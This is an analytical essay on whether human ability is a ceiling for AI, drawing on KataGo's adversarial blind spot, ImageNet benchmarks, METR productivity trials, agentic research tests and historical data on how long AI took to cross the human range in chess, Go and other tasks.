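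On the other hand, KataGo plays better than any human in nearly all positions in ordinary games, and training taught it to handle the original trap. Arguably, it lacks one specific ability within a game at which it is otherwise superhuman. In that case, it is superhuman against opponents who play to win in the usual ways, but not against someone who knows about the rings.

People have blind spots too. Optical illusions and sleight of hand fool them, and they lose chess games to traps their opponents prepared before the game. But a person who loses to a trap will usually look out for it next time. KataGo's network didn't change between games, so Pelrine could keep beating it the same way.

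The experiment also tested KataGo more harshly than any match tests a person. The adversary trained for the equivalent of about six years on a single graphics processor, against a fixed copy of KataGo. Nobody can practise for years against a frozen copy of a human champion, but if someone could, they might find weaknesses just as strange. The results show that KataGo has a weakness people don't share, but not that people would do better under the same attack.

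### Image recognition and ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that researchers used for an annual competition in the 2010s. For each photograph, a program chose five labels from a list of 1,000, and its answer counted as correct if one of the five was right. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, the reported human error rate was 5.1%, and a Microsoft program reached 4.94% in February 2015. People used this result to claim that machines had become superhuman at recognising images.

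The difference was about one image in 600, while around 6% of ImageNet's labels were wrong. People and the program also made different mistakes. People mixed up similar categories, such as dog breeds, or did not know that the right category was on the list. The program tended to fail when the answer depended on the picture's context. On a test with fewer dog breeds and more unusual scenes, people could easily have won.

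In 2019 Recht and colleagues released ImageNetV2, a test set with ten new photographs for each of the 1,000 labels. They followed the original collection method as closely as they could. Shankar and colleagues (2020) then compared trained people with programs on both sets, using labels that allowed for more than one correct answer. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes how a panel of five experts reviewed human and machine answers on 1,000 images. In the 2020 comparison, people did about as well on the new photographs as on the old ones, but every program did worse. By then, five years after the first claims of superhuman accuracy, the best programs had caught up with the best human on the original images overall, though people were still ahead at recognising objects.

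Some of the apparent progress had come from programs learning quirks of the original labels. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected better labels for the original images and found that recent programs had improved much less than their published scores suggested.

A test can also make programs look worse than they are. Researchers sometimes build a difficult test by keeping only the images that programs get wrong, but this also keeps images with wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) applied such a filter to ImageNetV2. With one guess per image, 36 programs averaged 72% on the full set and 23% on the images that passed the filter. Counting only images with verified labels raised the average to 45%, so almost half of the drop came from problems with the labels.

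### Experienced programmers with AI tools

Programs that do well on coding tests may be less useful in a real software project. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers. Each worked on a large open-source project, to which they had contributed for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

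The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Experts' forecasts were no more accurate, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

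- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it did not help.
- They knew the code very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, with 1.1 million lines of code on average.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project, such as why earlier contributors had done something in a particular way.

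Missing context is a common reason why systems that succeed in tests fail at work. A test question usually has to contain everything needed to answer it, whereas much of what an experienced employee knows is not written down. A newly hired expert would also lack this context but could pick it up over several months, while a model with no long-term memory starts again in each session.

The trial compared tasks on which developers could use AI with tasks on which they could not, so it did not measure how well AI works alone. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to these tasks, but left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules. Such an agent might have seemed nearly as capable as the developers on a test that checked only whether the code worked, but a maintainer could not have accepted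 its work without changes.

The result was also specific to this setting. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) reports on three randomised trials at companies, with 4,867 developers in all. Developers given an AI assistant that suggested code completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. That fits METR's finding that AI helped least where people already knew the code. However, the number of completed tasks can also rise if developers split their work into smaller pieces.

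### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. With AI, tasks now took the original developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

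METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have changed who took part. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but the trial is very weak evidence of how much.

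Self-reported figures are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median worker reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some less important jobs quick enough to be worth doing, such as building an interactive chart that a project does not need. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains. Since the developers in that trial misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points, all of these estimates may be unreliable.

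Faster programming does not always lead to more finished software either. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies and found that human review of code had become a bottleneck. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, companies that adopted AI agents produced 30% more lines of code, but their rate of completing planned tasks and features did not change significantly. The time from submitting a change to including it in the product rose by 49%, and the share of changes that reviewers sent back nearly doubled. A system that writes code much faster than any person could therefore add little to a company's output if people still had to check everything.

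### Office tasks and freelance projects

Two comparisons of AI with paid professionals gave very different results in autumn 2025. OpenAI's GDPval used tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. Professionals compared the AI's work with another professional's without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human work on just under half the tasks. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, used 240 real freelance projects. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

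Both figures describe models from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do now, but the reasons for the gap are more lasting. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which language models can produce fairly directly. The Remote Labor Index includes much more animation, architecture, 3D design and audio, which require the system to use specialised software and check how the result looks or sounds.

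The freelance projects were also longer on average, and a longer project has more parts that can go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has an 85% chance of getting each part of a project right, and a client rejects the project if any part is wrong. If the parts are independent, the AI succeeds at 44% of projects with five parts but only 4% of projects with 20. Two tests can therefore give very different results even when the AI is equally skilled at each part. Neither test measures the share of jobs that AI could take over, since most jobs also involve finding out what a client wants and dealing with changes along the way.

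### Research without a score to improve

AI research includes both kinds of task. Agents have beaten human experts at problems with a clear numerical target, such as training a small language model as fast as possible. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on problems without such a target. It used the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect a distribution shift in tables of data. The papers were not public, so the agents could not look up the answers.

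An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded each paper as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, except that the team had to fix a bug in the harness. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The original authors found some minor results interesting and noted that the agents' first ideas resembled their own.

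The agents' judgment was much worse. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no signal of that kind could. Its reviewer called this a "huge leap". Both agents spent less than half of their model budget. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach.

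Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, and saw nearly all the same failures. But they studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The experiment also had no human baseline. The original teams had worked for months, and most people, including many researchers in other fields, would probably have failed to produce an acceptable paper in six days. The experiment is good evidence that these agents could not replace the original researchers, but it does not show how the agents compare with a typical scientist given the same time. Newer models may do better.

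Training is a plausible cause of the difference between the two kinds of research task. A Go program learns who won at the end of every game and can play millions of games. An agent trying to make a program run faster can measure the result within minutes. But finding out whether a research question was worth asking may take months and depend on expert opinion. Developers therefore have far fewer clear results from which a system could learn good judgment.

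The same difficulty affects testing. METR warns in its survey report that benchmarks may favour tasks that are easy to evaluate. If developers train and test systems mainly on tasks that can be scored quickly and automatically, high scores will overstate how well the systems do on other work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how fast progress can be on tasks of this kind. In a pilot, people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight. The pilot did not include people without AI, and it cannot show whether Fable 5 is any better at choosing what to work on.

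### Changing the surroundings to suit machines

People can also change a machine's surroundings in its favour. Manufacturers print barcodes on tins of tomatoes, so a supermarket checkout does not need to recognise the tins by sight. Reading barcodes takes far less ability than recognising thousands of products, yet the scanner is faster and more accurate than a cashier who types in prices. But someone who tested the scanner on unmarked fruit would conclude that it was far below human level.

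Software companies can similarly write down the unwritten rules of a project, divide the work into parts with automatic tests and let AI do some of the checking. By March 2026, 80% of the companies in Chen and Stratton's sample used AI tools for code review, according to UA.News, though people still wrote more than three-quarters of the comments. Some developers in METR's second trial said they now chose different tasks to use AI's strengths. The same model may therefore do much better in a company that has reorganised its work than in one that has simply given its staff access.

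These changes cost money, and some surroundings are hard to change. A company can document its own code, but it can't make its competitors predictable or stop a criminal from looking for weaknesses. Where people can adapt the work to a system, it may replace workers even if it couldn't cope with the original conditions as well as they did. A comparison based on how people do the job today would then underestimate what the system could do in practice.

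## How quickly has AI passed through the range of human ability?

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the cleverest and least clever people seem very far apart to us because we deal only with other humans. We picture a scale with a "village idiot" at the bottom and Einstein at the top. On a scale of all possible minds, he thought, mice, chimpanzees, village idiots and Einstein would all be near the bottom, with the two humans almost touching, and the scale would extend far beyond Einstein.

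Yudkowsky based this on the similarity of human brains. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and may differ only by minor genetic "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either of theirs. He also thought that evolution had shaped human brains for hunting and for arguing over the meat, so even Einstein's was badly suited to physics. But when Douglas Hofstadter, a well-known writer on minds and machines, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he said that Einstein should be far to the right.

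The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same picture to predict how AI would develop. CSER, a research centre on existential risk, quotes a TED talk in which he said it would take many years of hard work for AI to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and more again to reach that of a village idiot. He said AI would not stop at human level, and that a few moments later it would be beyond the physicist Ed Witten.

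### Room above and speed of crossing

The diagram suggests that abilities far beyond those of the best humans are possible. It also seems to suggest that AI will go from poor to brilliant very quickly. These are separate conclusions, and people who argue about the diagram often consider only one.

*Plenty of Room Above Us* argues only that there is room above human ability. It describes the human level as a product of accidental biological limits, such as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull can pass through the birth canal, rather than a natural plateau. Neither of these limits applies to computers. If the argument is right, it counts against the claim that human ability is a ceiling for AI, however long AI takes to cross the human range.

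The conclusion about speed also requires that a short distance on the diagram take little time to cover. Suppose a mouse scores 10, a village idiot 99 and Einstein 101, on a scale that goes up to 10,000. If every point takes the same effort, AI will cross the human range almost at once. But if each point near 100 takes ten years of research, the crossing will take twenty years, even though the scale extends 9,899 points above Einstein.

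Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, agreed with Bostrom that the gap between two people is tiny compared with the gap between a person and a mouse, but denied that AI must therefore cross the smaller gap faster. He argued that the thinking that made Einstein exceptional is rare, so scientists know less about it than about the thinking everyone shares. He also objected that Bostrom's argument treats intelligence as a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly warns against inferring broad ability from a brilliant IQ test result, or a lack of general intelligence from strange mistakes. If there is no single scale, an AI could surpass Einstein at one task and still be worse than the village idiot at another.

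Similarity of brain design is also a poor measure of the distance between levels of intelligence. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky's essay first appeared, pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by this measure even a mouse is close to Einstein. The commenter thought this strengthened the case. But Bostrom expected AI to take many years to get from mouse to village idiot. If similar designs don't make that step quick, they give little reason to expect the step from village idiot to Einstein to be quick.

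### Broken rocket cars

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, offered a different explanation of why similar brains can perform so differently. The cleverest people may have better examples of the same brain design that everyone else has.

She compared people to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A rocket car slowed by a broken fuel tank may take only an afternoon to fix, because nearly all the work of designing a fast car is already done. An inventor whose first home-made car reaches two miles an hour may be two centuries away from building a fast one. AI developers are in the inventor's position, so they can't infer from the similarity of human brains that the next step will be easy.

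Grace suggested that harmful mutations cause some of the differences in ability between people. New mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection slowly removes them. The balance between these processes would produce a wide spread of ability no matter how hard it was to design a better brain, so the spread is weak evidence about how hard it is to improve AI. She acknowledged that it would be better evidence if the harm from a typical mutation matched the difficulty of a typical improvement.

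Grace's most extreme example was a dead person, whose brain closely resembles a living one. AI became more capable than a dead person long ago, but did not quickly surpass living people after that. One reader objected that a dead brain lacks electrical activity, which is what matters. Grace agreed, and replied that clever and less clever brains must also differ in important ways that aren't visible in their overall structure.

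The same reader asked whether computers might quickly become better examples of a single design. Grace thought this unlikely because the best AI at any time is the best anyone has managed to build, and developers putting so much effort into it would hardly leave easy faults unfixed. Her reply is less convincing now that OpenAI has tripled its scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings, which looks very much like fixing an easy fault.

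Another reader argued that human thinking can't be very different from that of other mammals, because natural selection turned early mammals into humans in roughly 100 million years and probably hadn't strongly favoured intelligence for most of that time. The reader thought an AI that could see as well as a mammal might therefore be most of the way to superhuman. Grace accepted that weak selection would imply a short distance between the best chimpanzee and the best human. But she knew of only about five cases in any field where progress had jumped by the equivalent of 15 years or more, and she expected even a great insight to take effect gradually.

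Grace's argument removes a reason to expect AI to cross the range of human ability quickly, but it gives no reason to expect a slow crossing. She and her colleagues at AI Impacts looked for one in the history of AI.

### How long the crossings took

AI Impacts collected dates for several tasks that machines had already mastered. English draughts is the game Americans call checkers.

| Task | Reached the bottom of the human range | Passed the top | Time to cross | Recorded progress afterwards |
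|---|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years | 13 years |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years | 14 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 years | 3 years |
| ImageNet | 2012 (untrained people) | 2015 (a trained person) | 3 years | 5 years |

Progress in draughts ended in 2007, when researchers worked out how to guarantee at least a draw from the opening position. The other figures in the last column stop in 2020 only because AI Impacts compiled them that year.

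Chess has the best data, because players have numerical Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

AI took about 49 years to go from beginner level at chess to above the human record, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). A beginner has a rating of about 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. A program was rated about 800 in 1957, and in 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902, just above the human record of 2882.

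Both dates are open to argument. The rating for 1957 comes from a chart by Hans Moravec that gives no source, and another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and using that as the end date would shorten the crossing to 40 years. AI Impacts chose the later date because winning one match doesn't establish a higher rating. The top of the human range also moves, since the best players now learn from programs and are probably stronger as a result.

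The time AI took to cross the human range in chess depends even more on where the range is taken to start. Programs gained 2,102 points in 49 years, an average of about 43 a year. At that rate, going from an average player to the top would have taken about 33 years, and going from a professional to the top about 16.

Go programs took either decades or months to pass through the range of human ability, depending on the starting point. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that programs took twenty years to go from losing to children, even when given a large head start, to beating everyone, but only six months to go from never having won a professional game to being overwhelming world champion.

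The other dates for Go are rough. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) could say only that programs were better than beginners by 1987, because early programs rarely entered tournaments and so had no ratings. She dated the end of the crossing to May 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. By October, a new version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the May version. Grace reasoned that if the May version could have won just 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have beaten him more often than not. This assumes that results against one opponent carry over to another, but they don't always, as the beginner-level program that beat KataGo shows.

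The evidence for draughts is even thinner, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* calls it somewhat unreliable. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose team solved the game in 2007, wrote that the program Arthur Samuel showed on television in 1956 could easily beat novices, but AI Impacts found its exact strength unclear. Counting from 1962, when Samuel's program beat a future state champion, gives 32 years instead of 38. In 1994, a program called Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley then withdrew because he had cancer, so Chinook took the title without having shown that it was the better player.

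The three years for ImageNet cover a much narrower range of ability. The untrained people in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) were five staff members and friends, who named between 74% and 89% of the pictures correctly, with a median of 81%. The trained human was one person who had studied the categories and got about 95% right. Programs had taken at least 14 years to reach the untrained group. If we started from the best of the five instead of the median, the crossing would begin after 2012, because that year's winning program scored only about 85%.

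These figures measure the progress of a whole research field. A single program can improve much faster. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, went from random moves to superhuman chess in hours of practice against itself. But researchers needed decades to learn how to build such a program, so its practice time doesn't show how quickly the field will cross the human range in a new area.

### Would general AI cross faster than a chess program?

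In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) inferred from games that general AI would probably take some time to progress from doing the least demanding jobs to doing AI research. AI had taken about two decades to cross the human range in backgammon, and it also seemed to be improving gradually at translation and driving. If AI crosses the human range slowly in each of many skills, and at different times, combining those skills shouldn't make its overall performance rise much faster.

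Grace also gave a reason for doubt, based on brain size. The standard deviation of brain size is about 10% of the average, so on a logarithmic scale a brain twice as large is about seven standard deviations larger. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, so doubling brain size would go with a gain of roughly two standard deviations in intelligence. She estimated this gain at about 300 Elo points in chess, whereas doubling a chess program's hardware added only 30 to 60 points.

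If these figures were right, an AI that used human-like methods would need only seven doublings of hardware to gain the 2,100 points between a beginner and the champion, while a traditional chess program would need between 35 and 70. But the estimate is very rough, because a correlation among people with ordinary brains doesn't establish what a brain twice the size would do, and Grace called each correlation problematic. The estimate is best read as a reason not to assume that every kind of AI will improve at the pace of chess programs.

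### Yudkowsky's reassessment in 2025

By 2025, language models were broad enough to test the prediction on something closer to general ability. A social media user wrote that the chart with the tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of youthful idealism, but said the crossing had still taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

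Readers disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded. Some had always taken the chart to be about the room for intelligence above Einstein's level, and saw nothing in recent progress that counted against it. Yudkowsky explained that he had conceded being wrong about the time needed to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein, not about the room above Einstein.

The error was large by his own earlier standards. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had forecast a local jump in AI ability over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. But five years is very short compared with the 49 years that chess took. His figure of 7% also counts only calendar time. Researchers have far more money and computing power now than in the 1950s, so recent years account for a much larger share of all the effort that has gone into AI.

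People have suggested several reasons why the crossing took longer than he expected:

- The human range is simply wide, as Grace argued, and similar brains were never good evidence that it was narrow.
- Language models make up for mediocre learning ability with enormous knowledge. Adding knowledge improves performance more gradually than improving the ability to learn would, so models move through the human range slowly. People still learn a new game from far fewer examples.
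- Models learn largely by imitating people, which may make progress beyond ordinary human work harder.
- Current models are not the kind of AI the chart was about, and the fast crossing will come later.

The last suggestion may be right, but it means that nothing today's models do could count against the prediction. Someone who accepts it can't then use those models' fast progress as evidence for the prediction.

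Another possible explanation is that AI's abilities are uneven. Slate Star Codex suggested in 2017 that computers might spend little time at human level on any one skill, but that their average across the skills a task requires could stay in the human range for years. Self-driving cars, for example, judged distances and reacted better than people but coped worse with ice or with animals on the road. Slate Star Codex found this explanation only partly satisfying, because it seemed a strange coincidence that the average should fall in the human range so often.

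The same essay considered the possibility that Hofstadter was right. Suppose mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, village idiots 50, average people 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that gained four points a year would match a chimpanzee after five years but need another 45 to match Einstein, and would spend most of that time within the human range. This would fit the slow record in games. Rapid progress could still follow, because evolution got from apes to humans quickly, which suggests that intelligence can be easy to increase once the basic design is in place.

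### Recent cases

Some recent crossings look much faster than those in games. Until late 2024 the best language models were poor at long chains of reasoning. In July 2025 two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's strongest school students. Yudkowsky thereby won a bet on that question with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The rise in mathematics scores from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as measured by Hendrycks and colleagues, fits the same pattern.

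The most dramatic example is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The model then solved the one problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the set saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

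The first score is for the original 50 problems, and the second is for a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI published in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) after dealing with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Part of the rise may come from the corrections, since a wrong answer key can lower a model's score, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best model in 2025 had in fact solved all of them, its true score would have been only about 47%.

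These 14 months are also not comparable with the 49 years for chess, because a system that scores 5% on research mathematics is already well above the bottom of the human range. An average adult would probably score zero. A closer comparison is the six months between the first win against a Go professional and the world championship. The 97.6% score is the share of problems solved, with no person's result for comparison, so it does not establish a date for AI passing the best mathematicians.

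### Does progress slow down at human level?

A slow crossing is different from a slowdown. If progress became much harder near human ability, as the ceiling claim predicts, AI should improve more slowly after reaching the best humans than before. In chess it did not. Programs gained about 43 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2006. From 2006 to 2020 the top rating rose from 2902 to 3558, or about 47 points a year. By the Elo formula, the program from 2020 would score about 98% against the one from 2006. (Computer ratings come largely from games between computers, so they are only roughly comparable with human ones.)

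The record for Go is much shorter but points to the same conclusion. The version of AlphaGo that won 89 of 100 games against its predecessor came only five months after the match with Ke Jie. Language models have no single human level to pass, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the length of task they can complete had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR later lowered some recent values by up to 20%, which is a small change compared with that difference.

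AI Impacts notes that accuracy on ImageNet rose more slowly after 2015 than before. But the error rate had already fallen from 15.3% to 4.5% in three years. Another improvement by the same factor would have brought it to about 1.3%, while around 6% of the labels were wrong. Programs had fewer and fewer correctly labelled pictures left to improve on, which would have slowed their progress whether or not human ability was a barrier.

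Driving is a better candidate for a stall within the human range. In 2017 Slate Star Codex suggested that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers. Driverless taxis have since carried passengers in several cities, so the stall was not permanent. One reader proposed that the pace of progress depended more on what was limiting it than on where the human level lay. Chess programs depended mainly on processing power, which grew steadily, whereas Go and driving needed new methods, which arrive in bursts. On this view, progress can stall at any level, including within the human range, and resume when someone finds a better method.

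### What the choice of tasks does to the evidence

AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists pages on how long AI took to cross the human range in chess, Go, draughts, the video game StarCraft and the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. Most of these examples are games, even with ImageNet added. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* acknowledges that its best examples are board games and that gradual crossings may be less common elsewhere. It mentions the quiz show Jeopardy!, where AI took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best. AI Impacts guessed that crossing the whole human range in Jeopardy! took at least ten years.

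Games may exaggerate the width of the human range. A reader of Grace's essay suggested that people choose competitive games in which practice makes a great difference. A chess champion has talent and years of training, while a beginner has no training, so the gap in their chess skill is much larger than the gap in their general abilities. The reader proposed giving every system equal task-specific training, or none, and measuring how quickly AI crosses the range as its general training improves, which chess ratings can't show.

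Some evidence suggests a wide range outside games. AI Impacts cites a 1957 finding that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often achieved at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. These people were in demanding fields, so the range across all adults should be wider. But here too, training and other advantages may account for much of the difference.

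Other kinds of selection make crossings look faster. A table of completed crossings leaves out tasks on which AI has been below the best humans for decades and still is. AI Impacts mentions robots that pick up and handle objects, which one expert estimated had moved less than 1% of the way to human level in 20 years. Modern benchmarks also tend to start with problems just beyond current models, and researchers stop using them once models solve nearly everything. These benchmarks therefore cover a short, steep part of the rise and don't record what happens afterwards.

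To detect a slowdown at human level, we would need a task with many years of reliable scores both below and above the best human, and with plenty of room left for improvement. Of the tasks in AI Impacts' table, only chess comes close. Progress in chess is evidence against a universal barrier at human ability, but chess is only one game, and programs can practise it without limit and always find out who won.

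## Does learning from people limit AI to what people can do?

Chess programs passed the best human players by searching through millions of moves and, later, by practising against themselves. Language models start from human writing instead, and much of their later training depends on tasks and ratings that people supply. If a system can't learn more than its teachers know, language models might stall near human ability even though chess programs did not. This is probably the best argument that learning from people limits AI to what people can do.

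### Copying is easier than discovering

Inventing calculus took two of the greatest mathematicians of the seventeenth century, but many teenagers now learn it in a year. People progress more slowly once they have learned what is known in their field, because they then have to discover things instead of learning them from others. The same may happen to AI. Human text condenses centuries of observation and trial and error, so a model that learns from it gets most of its picture of the world without repeating that work. To go further, the model would have to learn from the world itself, and running experiments is much slower than reading. AI could still exceed human ability, but each step beyond it would be much harder than the steps leading up to it.

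The argument gives a good reason to expect a slowdown somewhere, but not at the level of any one person. Suppose medicine has 50 specialties, and a typical specialist knows everything in one of them and a tenth of each of the others. That specialist knows roughly 12% of medicine. A model that copied all 50 specialists perfectly would know more than eight times as much without discovering anything new.

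AI may also make discoveries faster than people do, since developers can run many copies of a model at high speed. This would help more in fields like mathematics, where the work is mostly thinking, than in drug trials, where researchers have to wait to see whether patients recover.

A related argument is that an AI system may become harder to improve once it is about as capable as its developers. Since those developers are human, human level would then be a less arbitrary stopping point than it looks. But most people who write chess and Go programs play far worse than their programs do, so developers can clearly build systems that exceed their own ability at a task. The argument is stronger for AI research itself, where developers have to recognise which ideas are worth pursuing.

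### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, doubts that a model trained on human text could make certain discoveries. The paper calls his hypothesis the abstraction barrier. People formed concepts such as force and cause from their experience of the world, then put those concepts into words. Models absorb the words and recombine the concepts. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover a new basic concept, because that requires an agent that experiences the world and connects it to symbols. If he is right, an individual AI system might surpass people only through its speed and memory. Rapidly rising test scores would show that models are mastering what people have already defined and can check, but would be weak evidence that they can go beyond that.

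Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as usual, but the text contained only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

That seems right, but a scholar who had read everything written before Newton could not have done it either. Physicists needed more than two centuries to get from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's, and they relied on measurements nobody had made in Newton's time, such as precise observations of Mercury's orbit. The imaginary model lacks this evidence and may also lack the ability to form new concepts, so we could not tell which of the two caused its failure.

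A fairer test would give a model the information that one discoverer had. Developers could train it on text written before 1687, when Newton published his theory of gravity, let it request astronomical observations, and see whether it proposed a similar theory. Even this result would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from that period than developers use to train a modern model, so the model might fail only because it had too little training data. It might also succeed because the training data accidentally included later text, such as a modern editor's footnote.

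Genewein and colleagues also point out that a new scientific concept is useful only if it makes better predictions about the physical world. An AI might propose a thousand biological mechanisms in an afternoon, but testing them would still mean waiting for chemical reactions, because computers can't simulate a new organism accurately enough to replace the experiment. This would slow AI to the pace of laboratory science in some fields, but it would not stop AI at human level, because human scientists have to wait for the same experiments.

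### What human judges can reward

Developers often improve a language model by asking people to compare its answers and training it to produce more of the kind they prefer. This method depends on the judges' ability to recognise the better answer. Suppose they can pick the better of two legal arguments 90% of the time when both are of ordinary quality, but only 50% of the time when both are better than anything the judges could write. In the second case, the model learns nothing from their choices about which argument is stronger. Training may even favour the weaker argument if the judges prefer it because it is easier to read.

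Judging is often much easier than doing. Someone who can't cook can still tell which of two meals tastes better, and anyone can check a completed sudoku. Human judges can therefore train a model to do things that they can't do themselves. This training is limited by what people can recognise as good, which is sometimes far better than what they can produce. But some results take too long to judge. People may have to wait decades to find out whether a pension reform worked, and by then it is too late to reward the model that proposed it.

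Testing has a similar problem. Genewein and colleagues warn that once systems are well above human level, developers will have no human solutions to compare the systems' answers with, or will be unable to get human judgments fast enough. They suggest using AI to help create and score the tests, but they consider doing this for general ability while keeping the systems safe an open problem.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

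A language model is pretrained to predict text, though all three arguments treat it as an imitator. Yudkowsky has pointed out that predicting what someone will write can take more ability than writing it. Suppose someone multiplies the primes 89 and 97 and writes down the product, 8,633, followed by the two primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model given 8,633 has to find its factors to predict what comes next, which is harder. For primes with hundreds of digits, no known method would let an ordinary computer find the factors in any reasonable time.

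Scientific papers contain many examples that are less artificial. A chemist who reports that a reaction yielded 62% of the expected product only had to weigh the result. To predict that number from the description of the method, a model would have to understand the reaction better than the chemist did before running it.

The training task therefore doesn't limit models to the ability of the people who wrote the text, but models won't necessarily surpass them. No amount of training on such lists will teach a model to factor enormous numbers if no feasible method exists, and a model can make good predictions on average while failing at the hardest ones.

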